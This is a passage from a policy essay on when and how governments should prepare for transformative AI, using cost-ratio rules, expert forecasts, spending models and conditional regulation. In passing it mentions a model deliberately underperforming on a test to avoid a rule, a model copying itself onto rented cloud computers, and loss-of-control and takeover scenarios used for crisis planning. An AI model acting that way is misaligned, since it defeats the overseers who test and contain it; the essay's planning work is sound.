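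People who doubt AI's promise often want it regulated. In an April 2025 Pew study, 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts. Yet 58 per cent of the public and 56 per cent of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Gebru and Bender regard talk of superintelligence as hype and want strict rules on the companies, while Ball expects superintelligence and wants to wait. A government therefore does not have to convince people of short timelines before it can regulate.

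The harder problem is that people want AI rules but don't care much about them. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone said AI. Legislators can ignore a weakly held majority opinion when a few companies strongly oppose it. This also helps explain why many voters may support a rule in a poll and not notice its repeal.

### Deciding late, and deciding ahead of the public

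If a democracy does not prepare, companies are the first to make the decisions about AI. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI chose what to pause and what evidence would be enough to restart, and voters had no say. The company may have chosen well, but outsiders could not check its decisions or vote out the people who made them.

If the danger becomes plain, power passes to the executive. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it, and the House of Commons dealt with all its stages in one day. On 26 March, ministers made the lockdown rules for England under an older public-health law. The Commons did not vote on those rules until 4 May, after ministers had already amended them. Few members would have voted against a lockdown in March, but Parliament lost the chance to debate who could leave home, for what reasons, and how the police could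 enforce the rules.

Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. An emergency law on AI might give officials control of data centres or access to private messages, and the same officials would then judge whether they still needed those powers. California spent 19 months debating AI legislation, from SB 1047 to SB 53, and a government acting in a crisis has no time for such a long debate.

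Ball objects to officials acting before voters see a need, partly on grounds of legitimacy, because it burdens people on the basis of a forecast they have not accepted and may never have heard. He also doubts that such policies will last. France planned to raise its carbon tax on fuel every year, with the next increase due in January 2019. Protesters in yellow vests began blocking roads in November 2018, and within weeks the government had cancelled the increase. The rate stayed at its 2018 level for years. Most of the protesters accepted climate science but objected to an unfair burden, which shows that people can believe in a danger without consenting to a particular remedy.

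The need for consent also tempts officials to exaggerate. In 1976 the CDC deliberately played down the comparison with the 1918 pandemic, and a member of the health secretary's staff then raised it in a memorandum to the White House. A frightening comparison helps a programme through Congress but makes the disappointment worse if nothing happens. The road-salting experiment is evidence against exaggerating, since people who were told the odds trusted the forecasts more. However, nobody has tested whether voters would accept a law based on a 5 per cent chance.

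How much public consent a government needs depends on what it is preparing. It can hire testers out of an ordinary budget with little public debate, and if the forecast is wrong, few people will have noticed the cost. Rules that bind a handful of rich companies already have majority support, though it is shallow. A lasting restriction on development would need much more support, because it would deny people medicines and services they might otherwise have had. Social adaptation may be the most vulnerable to public opposition. Higher unemployment insurance contributions would resemble the French fuel tax, since workers would see them on every payslip before they saw any job losses.

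## When to start, given uncertain arrival dates

A government that has public support for a preparation still has to decide when to begin. It can decide without knowing when transformative AI will arrive if it has an estimated timeline, the preparation's lead time, and a rough idea of the yearly costs of being ready too early and too late.

Let *O* be the yearly cost of being ready before there is any need, and *U* the yearly cost of being unready after transformative AI has arrived. Suppose a government plans to have a testing institute ready in 2032 and is considering 2033 instead. The delay saves *O* if transformative AI has not arrived by 2032 and costs *U* if it has. If *F* is the chance that it has arrived by the planned date, the delay on average saves (1 − *F*) × *O* and costs *F* × *U*, so it stops being worthwhile when *F* reaches *O* ÷ (*O* + *U*). The government should be ready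 on the date when the chance of arrival reaches that figure, and should start one lead time earlier. Shopkeepers use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to order when unsold copies are worthless.

The date by which the government should be ready depends on the cost ratio, *U* divided by *O*, where *U* is the cost of a year of being unready and *O* is the cost of a year of being ready too soon. At a ratio of 9, the government should be ready by the time the chance that transformative AI has arrived reaches 10 per cent. At a ratio of 1, it should aim for the median arrival date.

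Suppose two forecasters both think the chance of arrival is the same every year. One puts the median arrival date 6 years away, which implies a chance of about 11 per cent a year. The other puts it 24 years away, which implies about 2.8 per cent a year.

| Cost ratio | Chance of arrival by the best readiness date | Be ready in (median 6 years) | Be ready in (median 24 years) | Start a five-year preparation (median 6) | Start a five-year preparation (median 24) |
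|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 years | 3.6 years | At once | At once |
| 3 | 25% | 2.5 years | 10 years | At once | In 5 years |
| 1 | 50% | 6 years | 24 years | In 1 year | In 19 years |

At a cost ratio of 9, the two forecasters' readiness dates are nearly three years apart, but both should start now because a five-year preparation begun today would still miss both dates. At a ratio of 3, one forecaster should start now and the other should wait five years.

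If transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, a government should start preparing immediately when its cost ratio is above 1 ÷ (2^(*L*/*M*) − 1), where *L* is the lead time in years and *M* is the median number of years until arrival.

| Lead time | Start at once if the cost ratio is above (median 6 years) | The same (median 24 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.2 | 34 |
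| 5 years | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The dispute over timelines affects whether to start a five-year preparation now only if being late costs between 1.3 and 6.4 times as much as being early. For a one-year preparation, the range is 8 to 34, and a government that believes the longer timeline can often wait. Few governments could wait on a ten-year reform under either timeline unless being early is expensive.

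A government whose forecast gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving each year may calculate that it should start preparing in five years. If five years pass without its arrival, the median arrival date will be as far away as before, so repeating the calculation will again give "in five years". The government will start only if its forecast or its costs change, or when transformative AI arrives. Waiting isn't a mistake on this forecast, since a year without arrival makes starting no more urgent. But this means the government's only decision each year is whether to start now.

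The rule assumes that preparation does not change the arrival date, so it suits capacity, social adaptation and most binding rules better than restrictions on development, which can delay arrival.

### When the loss comes all at once

If someone steals a dangerous model, or a group uses AI to seize power, most of the harm may happen at once, and getting ready a year later won't reduce it. Call that single loss *D*. Putting off readiness for a year saves *O* but adds an expected loss of *D* times the chance of arrival in that year. So the government should be ready once the yearly chance of arrival exceeds *O* ÷ *D*. If the lead time is five years, it should start preparing when the chance of arrival in the year five years ahead exceeds that threshold.

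If the loss is 20 times the yearly cost of readiness, the threshold is 5 per cent. A government that expects an 11 per cent chance of arrival every year should then prepare at once, while one that expects 2.8 per cent shouldn't prepare at all. If the loss is 100 times the yearly cost, the threshold is 1 per cent and both should prepare at once. Their best choices differ only when the loss is between about 9 and 35 times the yearly cost.

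For a testing institute that costs $100 million a year, that range is roughly $0.9 billion to $3.5 billion. People who worry about stolen models usually expect much larger losses, so for them the timeline hardly affects whether to build the institute. For a rule that costs the economy $10 billion a year in lost products, the range is $90 billion to $350 billion. Many plausible disasters would cause losses within or below that range, so the timeline may well determine whether the rule is worth having.

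### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about what they are forecasting and when it will come. By August 2025, about 1,700 people had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, and their median date was July 2032. To count, a system must pass a set of tests that includes robotics and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. Sarma and colleagues think this standard is easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. The median was June 2033 in October 2025, and the site's list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026.

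*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* records that in February 2025 the Metaculus median was mid-2030. In all four snapshots, the median date was five to eight years ahead, roughly as it would be if the yearly chance of arrival were constant. The pattern predates Metaculus. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions, based on a small sample, in which forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction.

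In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own forecast and compares several others, including one by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo also forecasts an earlier milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

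The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their median answers: an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a date of 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | Spread |
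|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A system that passes a fixed set of tests | October 2032 | A quarter of the probability before October 2028, a quarter after June 2045 (as of October 2025) |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% chance between 2027 and some time after 2050 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% chance between 2029 and about 2126 |
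| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 20% chance of none before 2100 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 | Many individual ranges extend to centuries |

Definitions alone can move the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that are better than people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The right forecast also depends on the preparation, since a testing institute may be needed years before better unemployment insurance. A government that planned its unemployment insurance around Kokotajlo's date for automated programming would probably be ready too soon.

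Suppose a preparation takes five years. Kokotajlo thinks there is a better than even chance of arrival within that time, so by his forecast a government should start at once even if being unready costs no more than being ready early. Ord puts the chance at about one in five, so by his forecast it should start at once if being unready costs more than four times as much as being ready early. The Forecasting Research Institute's answers imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. If the yearly chance is constant until then, the chance of arrival in the next five years is about 10 per cent, and the government should start at once if being unready costs more than roughly nine times as much. So all three forecasts support starting a five-year preparation at once if being unready costs more than about ten times as much as being ready early.

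Forecasters disagree less about early dates than about medians. Kokotajlo's median is eight years earlier than Ord's, but the dates by which they give a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI, 2027 and 2029, are only two years apart. If preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early, only those early dates matter in deciding when to start.

The width of a forecast can therefore matter as much as its median. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038, and so does one that spreads all its probability evenly between 2034 and 2042. At a cost ratio of 9, Ord's forecast means being ready by 2029, and the narrower one means being ready by late 2034. A government that needs five years to prepare is already late on Ord's forecast, but on the narrower one it could wait about three years before starting.

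Kokotajlo's forecast also shows that the yearly chance can rise and then fall. Ord calculates from it a 28 per cent chance that AI matching the top experts arrives in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after, and 24 per cent later still. If it hasn't arrived by the start of each term, these figures imply a yearly chance of about 11 per cent in this term, 15 per cent in the next and 10 per cent in the one after. A government that faces a single loss and has a threshold between 11 and 15 per cent should aim to be ready for the next term, and could stand down after it. Real thresholds are usually far lower, since a threshold of 12 per cent means the loss is only about eight times the yearly cost of staying ready.

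### If it never comes

Transformative AI may never arrive. Only 1.4 per cent of the probability on Metaculus fell after 2199, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 20 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive before 2100. Sarma and colleagues assume that the present growth in investment and computing will continue, but say that technical limits, tight credit, public opposition or regulation could prevent this.

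A 20 per cent chance of "never" delays the start date by less than one might expect. The government still gets ready when the total chance of arrival reaches *O* ÷ (*O* + *U*), but that takes longer. With a cost ratio of 9, the readiness date moves from 0.9 to 1.2 years away on the short timeline and from 3.6 to 4.6 on the long one. With a ratio of 1, the date moves from 6 to 8.5 years away and from 24 to 34. When being early costs as much as being late, a 50 per cent chance of "never" means the government shouldn't prepare at all, because the chance of arrival by any date stays below a half.

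Quiet years should also raise a government's estimate of the chance that transformative AI will never come. Suppose it starts with a 20 per cent chance of "never" and otherwise expects a median arrival time of six years. After 12 quiet years, the chance of "never" has risen to 50 per cent. If being unprepared would cause a single loss equal to the cost of 20 years of readiness, the government should prepare now and close the programme after about 14 quiet years. Announcing that closing date at the start would follow Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to say in advance what would change the plan.

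### Quick measures and slow ones

Short timelines favour preparations that a government can finish quickly. If the median arrival date is six years away, a preparation that takes one year has an 89 per cent chance of being ready in time. The chance falls to 56 per cent for a preparation that takes five years and 31 per cent for one that takes ten. If the median is 24 years away, the chances are 97, 87 and 75 per cent respectively.

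If a late preparation is worthless, a measure that takes five years to put in place must be worth 1.6 times as much as a one-year measure to be the better choice on the short timeline, and 1.1 times as much on the long one. A new system of unemployment insurance that covers most workers may well be worth ten times as much as a small emergency fund. It is also still useful if it starts a year late, so even people who expect transformative AI in six years should not abandon it, though they have good reason to begin with the fund.

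Ord makes a similar calculation for people who work on AI risk. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including writing and publication. His forecast gives a one in five chance that the book will come too late, which cuts its expected value by 20 per cent. He thinks people often have one option several times better than their next best, so a reduction of this size rarely changes the choice. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or training students. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the "AI governance" field he was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to consult them.

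Ord also gives an opposing reason. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so work done now is worth more, and he thinks this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. His figures are personal guesses, and he is generalising from projects that turned out well, but his argument does counter the claim that anyone who takes short timelines seriously must drop all slow work.

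### What a long wait does to a rule

If transformative AI is decades away, a rule adopted today has more time to stop fitting the technology. If a rule that still fits has a 10 per cent chance of ceasing to fit each year, and AI's yearly chance of arrival is constant, the rule has about a 52 per cent chance of fitting when transformative AI comes if the median arrival date is 6 years away, and about 22 per cent if it is 24. In the 24-year case, the danger must be nearly five times as likely or nearly five times as harmful to justify the same cost as a rule certain to fit. Revising the rule every few years would keep it much more likely to fit, but legislatures seldom do this.

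The world around the rule changes too. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models. If transformative AI comes in 2035, other companies may lead, perhaps after a collapse in investment has ruined the present ones. China may have invaded Taiwan, where factories make most advanced chips, and unemployment may be in double figures. He gives American export controls on chips as an example of a policy whose value depends on the date. They may give the United States an advantage if transformative AI comes soon, but by 2035 they might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. That is speculation, but the mechanism is familiar from other trade restrictions. Because the controls could be sensible on one timeline and harmful on the other, their supporters need a view about dates, which supporters of a testing institute don't.

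The option value of waiting before writing detailed rules is also larger on long timelines, because there is more time to learn.

### How fast the change comes

Forecasters who agree on the date can still disagree about how much warning there will be. If firms and researchers see the change coming three years ahead, a government can start preparing then, which effectively cuts a five-year lead time to two years. The cost ratio above which it should start at once then rises from 1.3 to 3.8 on the short timeline and from 6.4 to about 17 on the long one. If the warning is as long as the lead time, the government can wait for the signs. Governments might therefore be less ready for a sudden change in 2045 than for a gradual one that began in 2030.

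Sarma and colleagues write that electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity in American factories, but that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They also summarise Tom Davidson's model of AI development, which suggests that AI might go from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace human researchers in only a few years, because each improvement helps to produce the next.

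The speed of change also matters in itself if institutions don't keep pace with the technology, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to living through the last hundred years of inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If they are right, *U* is much larger when change is fast, because a government misses more events in each year it is unready. A high *U* moves the start date earlier even if the arrival date hasn't changed.

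How much warning governments get depends on what they can observe. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone with a long timeline should reconsider if an AI system completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if AI does more than half of AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 50 per cent threshold. But it shows that such an indicator can go from negligible to substantial within six months, and almost any preparation takes longer than that. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may not want to share these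 figures, since each fears the competitive or regulatory consequences.

### Whether to lean towards short timelines

Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against giving short timelines extra weight. Under the start-date rule, these are claims about the cost ratios of different preparations. A testing institute has a high ratio because setting one up early costs little. A licensing law may have a low ratio because the products it prevents count toward *O*.

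A government that uses the cost ratio already gives extra weight to short timelines. At a ratio of 9, it plans only for the earliest tenth of its forecast. If it also shortens the forecast "to be safe", it counts its worry about being late twice. Suppose its median forecast is 24 years away but it uses 6 instead. It would start a one-year preparation at once, when its actual forecast and a ratio of 9 would let it wait 2.6 years. Sarma and colleagues advise that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This works as a shortcut for a government that hasn't estimated its costs, but not as an extra margin for one that has.

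They also divide policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives. They say strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, while waiting to see how workers fare makes sense only if timelines are long. They want governments to state which assumption each policy needs and to reassess it as evidence arrives. In their view, forecasts are most useful for choosing which situations to plan for. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

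Ord argues for planning over the whole range of possible arrival dates. He thinks a narrow forecast is hard to justify because experts who know the evidence disagree, and each gives a wide spread. He warns ministers against picking whichever date suits them because some expert considers it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it will probably last until the events themselves, when only blunt measures will be left.

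He also favours some hedging, by which he means giving short timelines more effort than their probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared if transformative AI came early. He thinks governments hedge too little, though people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and he suspects that some of them are betting on an early date. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he lists choosing the plan that minimises regret, rather than the one that does the most good, as a common mistake. Someone who minimises regret might drop the five-year book because finishing it too late would be painful, even though it would very likely be finished in time.

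A reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* on both the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong accepted that the range is wide but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if the date is late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if the date is early. This is convincing for capacity, since testers hired for 2028 can still test in 2040. It is much less convincing for detailed rules, which may no longer fit by 2040, or for policies like the chip controls, which may have done harm by then.

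### Tiny chances of vast losses

Like the asymmetry argument, the start-date rules set no minimum probability for starting to prepare, so if the possible loss is large enough, the probability required falls almost to zero. The objection is that a tiny chance of a vast loss would then determine every decision, including whether to prepare for dangers that hardly anyone believes in.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) supposes that AI poses a one-time risk of killing everyone at the end of a period, usually ten years. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In his main case the risk is 1 per cent, but spending a whole year's national output would remove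 only a quarter of it, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best plan is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

In this calculation, the best share of output to spend each year depends less on when the danger arrives than on how much of the risk the spending can remove. The best share is 16.9 per cent if the danger is 5 years away and 10.2 per cent if it is 20 years away. It falls from 15.8 to 5.9 per cent if only a fifth of the risk can be removed.

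Jones also finds that the best spending is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1: what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of output; the number of years available; and the share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove. In the main case, the product is 0.6 × 10 × 0.5, or 3. If spending is five times less effective, the product is 0.6, and people should spend nothing. The same is true if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

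In Jones's model, a tiny chance of everyone's death does not by itself justify spending, because he gives each life a large but limited value and, in his main case, counts only people alive now. Counting a future population as large as today's raises the best share to spend from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. To justify spending against a one-in-a-million risk, the loss would have to be a few thousand times larger than in his main case. Counting everyone who might ever live can easily make it that large. The objection is therefore strong against arguments that rely on vast future populations, but weak against preparing for a risk of about 1 per cent. Most surveyed AI researchers put the risk higher than that.

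Unlimited stakes can be used to argue for racing ahead as easily as for holding back. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner may prefer to do without transformative AI if the risk of extinction can't be removed. This preference can reverse if there is no limit to how much better life can become with more wealth, because the enormous gains from successful AI may then outweigh the loss of everyone.

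The start-date rules need a similar correction for effectiveness. If a preparation would prevent only a share *e* of the loss, the government should be ready once the yearly chance exceeds *O* ÷ (*e* × *D*). If the loss *D* is 100 times the yearly cost *O*, a preparation that would prevent all of the loss is worth having once the yearly chance exceeds 1 per cent. If it would prevent only a hundredth of the loss, the threshold rises to 100 per cent, so it is never worth having.

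Because nobody knows the true values, Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from zero to 2 per cent and the other main quantities over wide ranges. The best share of output to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds. He told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The average may not be the right budget, because each run finds the best spending for a government that knows the values, and the best choice for one that doesn't may be different. Jones also doesn't specify what the money should buy. Eight per cent of American output is about $2.5 trillion a year, far more than testers and safety researchers could use well.

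## Preparations that keep their value when the forecast is wrong

Jones estimated how much a country might spend on AI risk but did not say what it should buy. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, list measures governments could fund. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". The strategy should be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2029 or 2045, and whatever form it takes.

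They assume there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how best to handle either. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the institutions for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt the ten years. Libertarians such as Adam Thierer, who would leave AI mostly to existing law and voluntary standards, would doubt the need for new oversight. Someone who accepts all four assumptions has little reason to oppose building capacity now. Winter and Bullock concede that if progress in AI stalls, most of what they propose will be redundant.

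Under the first of their measures, companies would publish some facts about their models and safety plans, so that outsiders can check them, and would report more sensitive facts privately to a government agency. Winter and Bullock say that the Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Independent audits would come next.

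They would also protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 protects only staff whose work involves catastrophic risk, and the state's older law protects people who report lawbreaking. But a model can be dangerous without anyone breaking a law. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security holes in software. Releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. A bill by Senator Chuck Grassley would protect staff who report "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety.

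Governments would test models themselves, pay for independent testers, help developers protect model files from theft, and hire more experts. Britain gives its testing institute about ten times as much money as the United States gives its own, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain's funding is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of experts from private firms whom governments could call on in an emergency.

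Finally, they want regulators rather than legislatures to define which AI systems a law covers, because an agency can change a definition faster. But this flexibility can weaken political support for a bill. Early drafts of California's SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update. The fixed $100 million threshold, which went out of date, was a concession to the bill's critics, probably added to reassure start-ups that the bill would not reach them.

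### A 95 per cent chance of waste

Winter and Bullock would spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these measures. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of some good effect would justify the cost a thousand times over.

Suppose a testing institute costs $1 billion over ten years and has a 5 per cent chance of success. It breaks even if success is worth $20 billion, and returns a thousand times its cost if success is worth $20 trillion. By Jones's method, cutting every American's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion. So the institute breaks even if success lowers the risk by about six in a million, but a thousandfold return requires a cut of about 0.6 percentage points. That is more than half of the 1 per cent risk in Jones's main case, which is a lot to expect from one institute. The money is probably well spent, but the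 thousandfold return is an exaggeration.

When the stakes are this large, the price of a measure hardly matters, and its value depends on whether it is more likely to help or to harm. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of preventing a $20 trillion loss and a 2 per cent chance of causing one is worth $600 billion on average. If the chance of causing the loss is 6 per cent, the measure is a mistake even if it is free. Winter and Bullock allow for this by supporting only measures that are likely to do more good than harm, but their case then depends mostly on that judgement.

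A preparation can do harm by giving officials a power they misuse. Winter and Bullock cite a dispute in which, as they see it, the American Department of War used powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime against Anthropic because of its position in a contract negotiation. They left wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. A testing team is much harder to abuse, though an agency that holds every developer's secrets could leak them or use them to favour one company.

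Political capital is also scarcer than money, and a measure that costs companies little can still use up a great deal of it. In 2026 the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill much like SB 53. In February the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

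A government can borrow to pay for more preparations, but its legislature has limited time. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If it enacts only one AI law in a session, a measure with a 5 per cent chance of mattering may displace one with a 20 per cent chance, even though both meet Winter and Bullock's test.

The same is true of experts. Suppose 200 people in a country can design a good test for dangerous abilities, and most already work on safety at AI companies. If the government hires 50 of them from the companies, the companies have 50 fewer people for their own testing. The country gains only the difference between the value of their government work and the value of what they would have done otherwise. That difference may still be large, since a government tester doesn't depend on the developer for a salary. But when experts are this scarce, a 95 per cent chance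 that their work will be wasted is a good reason to give them other work. The reserve corps partly solves this problem, because its members keep their jobs until the government needs them.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Winter and Bullock also recommend conditional rules, which a legislature adopts now but which take effect only if a stated trigger is met. Some AI companies have made similar voluntary promises, known as "if-then commitments". The legislature must decide what triggers the rule, who checks whether the trigger has been met, what people must then do, and when the duty ends. The table gives an invented rule for a dangerous AI system and a real one for unemployment, the American extended benefits programme, which dates from 1970.

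| | Dangerous AI system (invented) | Job loss (existing American law) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | With its safeguards off, a model attacks targets it was not told to attack in more than 10% of simulated runs | Over 13 weeks, at least 5% of insured workers in a state claim benefits, and the rate is at least a fifth higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years |
| Measurement | A government institute runs the test before release; refusing the test counts as failing it | The state counts claims every week |
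| Duty | The developer may not release the model until the institute confirms that its safeguards work | The government pays up to 13 more weeks of benefits |
| Expiry | The duty ends when the safeguards pass; the law lapses after five years unless renewed | Payments stop when the rate no longer meets the test |

In the British tests of OpenAI's models, the older model would have stayed below this trigger. GPT-6 Astra, at 29.2 per cent, would have exceeded it, and its release would have had to wait until the institute had checked its safeguards. Nobody would have needed to predict when such a model would appear. The institute published those results only after the release had begun, so the rule would also have to set the date of the test.

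The unemployment rule doesn't require anyone to prove that AI caused the job losses. But the 13-week average delays the money by about three months. Because the rate must also be higher than in earlier years, payments can stop while unemployment is still high, so in 2010 Congress let states use a longer comparison period. Graduates who can't find a first job don't count as insured workers, so the trigger could miss them if AI mainly reduced hiring.

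In the two-period example, the value of a conditional rule depends on how accurate its trigger is. The rule costs 10 a period, the danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and the harm is 100. Let *g* be the chance that the trigger misses a real danger and *v* the chance that it goes off when the danger is not real. If the rule prevents all the harm once it takes effect, its expected cost is 2 + 18*g* + 8*v*. When both error rates are 20 per cent, the total is 7.2, or 9.2 with the testing institute that does the measuring. Acting at once costs at least 12, and waiting with an institute but no conditional rule costs 10. If *g* rises to 50 per cent and *v* stays at 20 per cent, the conditional rule costs 14.6 with the institute included, more than either alternative.

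A missed danger thus causes more than twice the loss of a false trigger, and about 25 times the loss for a harm of 1,000. This makes Leicht's main objection serious. He thinks any trigger will be either too vague or too specific. If a panel of experts decides when a rule applies, companies can't plan. If the rule names a test, a company can train its model for the test, or have it do badly on purpose to avoid the rule. Refusal clauses and secret test questions make this harder, and an employee with whistleblower protection might report it, but nobody has shown that these measures are enough.

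Leicht doubts that other signals would do better. Computing power is a poor guide because the same chips can serve many kinds of AI. Economic figures are reliable but late, and a sudden improvement in AI could do harm before the next quarterly figures come out. This objection is strong for dangerous systems but weaker for unemployment. A delay of a few months hurts people who lose their jobs, but the government can make up the missed payments.

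His other objection is that legislators get no credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect and may never have one. He allows that this matters less when few voters are paying attention, which may be why extended benefits have lasted so long. But voters now pay attention to AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterm elections. Those voters will probably want visible action, so a legislature could put a conditional rule in the same law as a duty that starts at once, such as publishing safety plans.

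Leicht thinks small measures have a similar problem. He supports transparency, whistleblower protection and outside testing, but doubts that anyone can build a political movement by calling AI the riskiest invention ever and then asking for minimal provisions. The same complaint could also be made against radical optionality, because its budget is far more radical than its other measures.

### Planning for the response

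A trigger works only if the people who set it guessed the right kind of danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis, as defence planners have long done. Britain shows the risk of planning for a specific danger. An influenza pandemic topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its plans did not allow for a disease that spread through people without symptoms. Britain's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, which rules out much of what forecasters expect from AI.

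Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency make the cloud company shut the machines down.

Mengesha and colleagues collected 28 scenarios of this kind, grouped into loss of control over AI, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. The cyberattack scenarios, for example, differ in whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI acted without human approval, and how many people had access to it. They then listed 65 actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, they asked whether each action would help, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether anything else could replace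 it. They also rated how well each action would work and how much damage it would do.

Only 13 of the 65 actions have been rated so far, with at most two ratings each, so the results are mainly an illustration. Mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ways of choosing priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to decide the outcome, under which containing a model in use came first, in 32 per cent of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent. A government could improvise only one of the 13 actions in most cases.

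Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 actions at once, with no substitutes. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of managing each action, and the chances are independent, it has a 28 per cent chance of managing all 12. Making one action certain raises that only to 31 per cent, while raising every action to 99 per cent gives 89 per cent. This complicates Winter and Bullock's claim that almost any marginal improvement is worth buying, because in such crises most of the value comes from having all 12 actions ready.

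The method still depends on prediction, because someone has to choose the scenarios. Of the 15 scenarios behind a similar American list, 12 were terrorist attacks, and the list was also weighted toward terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues left out job loss and did all the scoring themselves. They stopped at 13 actions because expert time was short. They say the method shows what a government should be able to do but not when to pay for it. Two of their recommendations cost almost nothing at any date: naming a lead agency for each type of crisis, and checking which contacts officials already have with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators.

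### Too weak or too strong

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, thinks all of this misses the danger. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence everywhere. He wants strong countries to ban it at home and use their control over chips to stop others from building it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he adds that governments should not wait for another "warning shot", which a conditional rule would have them do.

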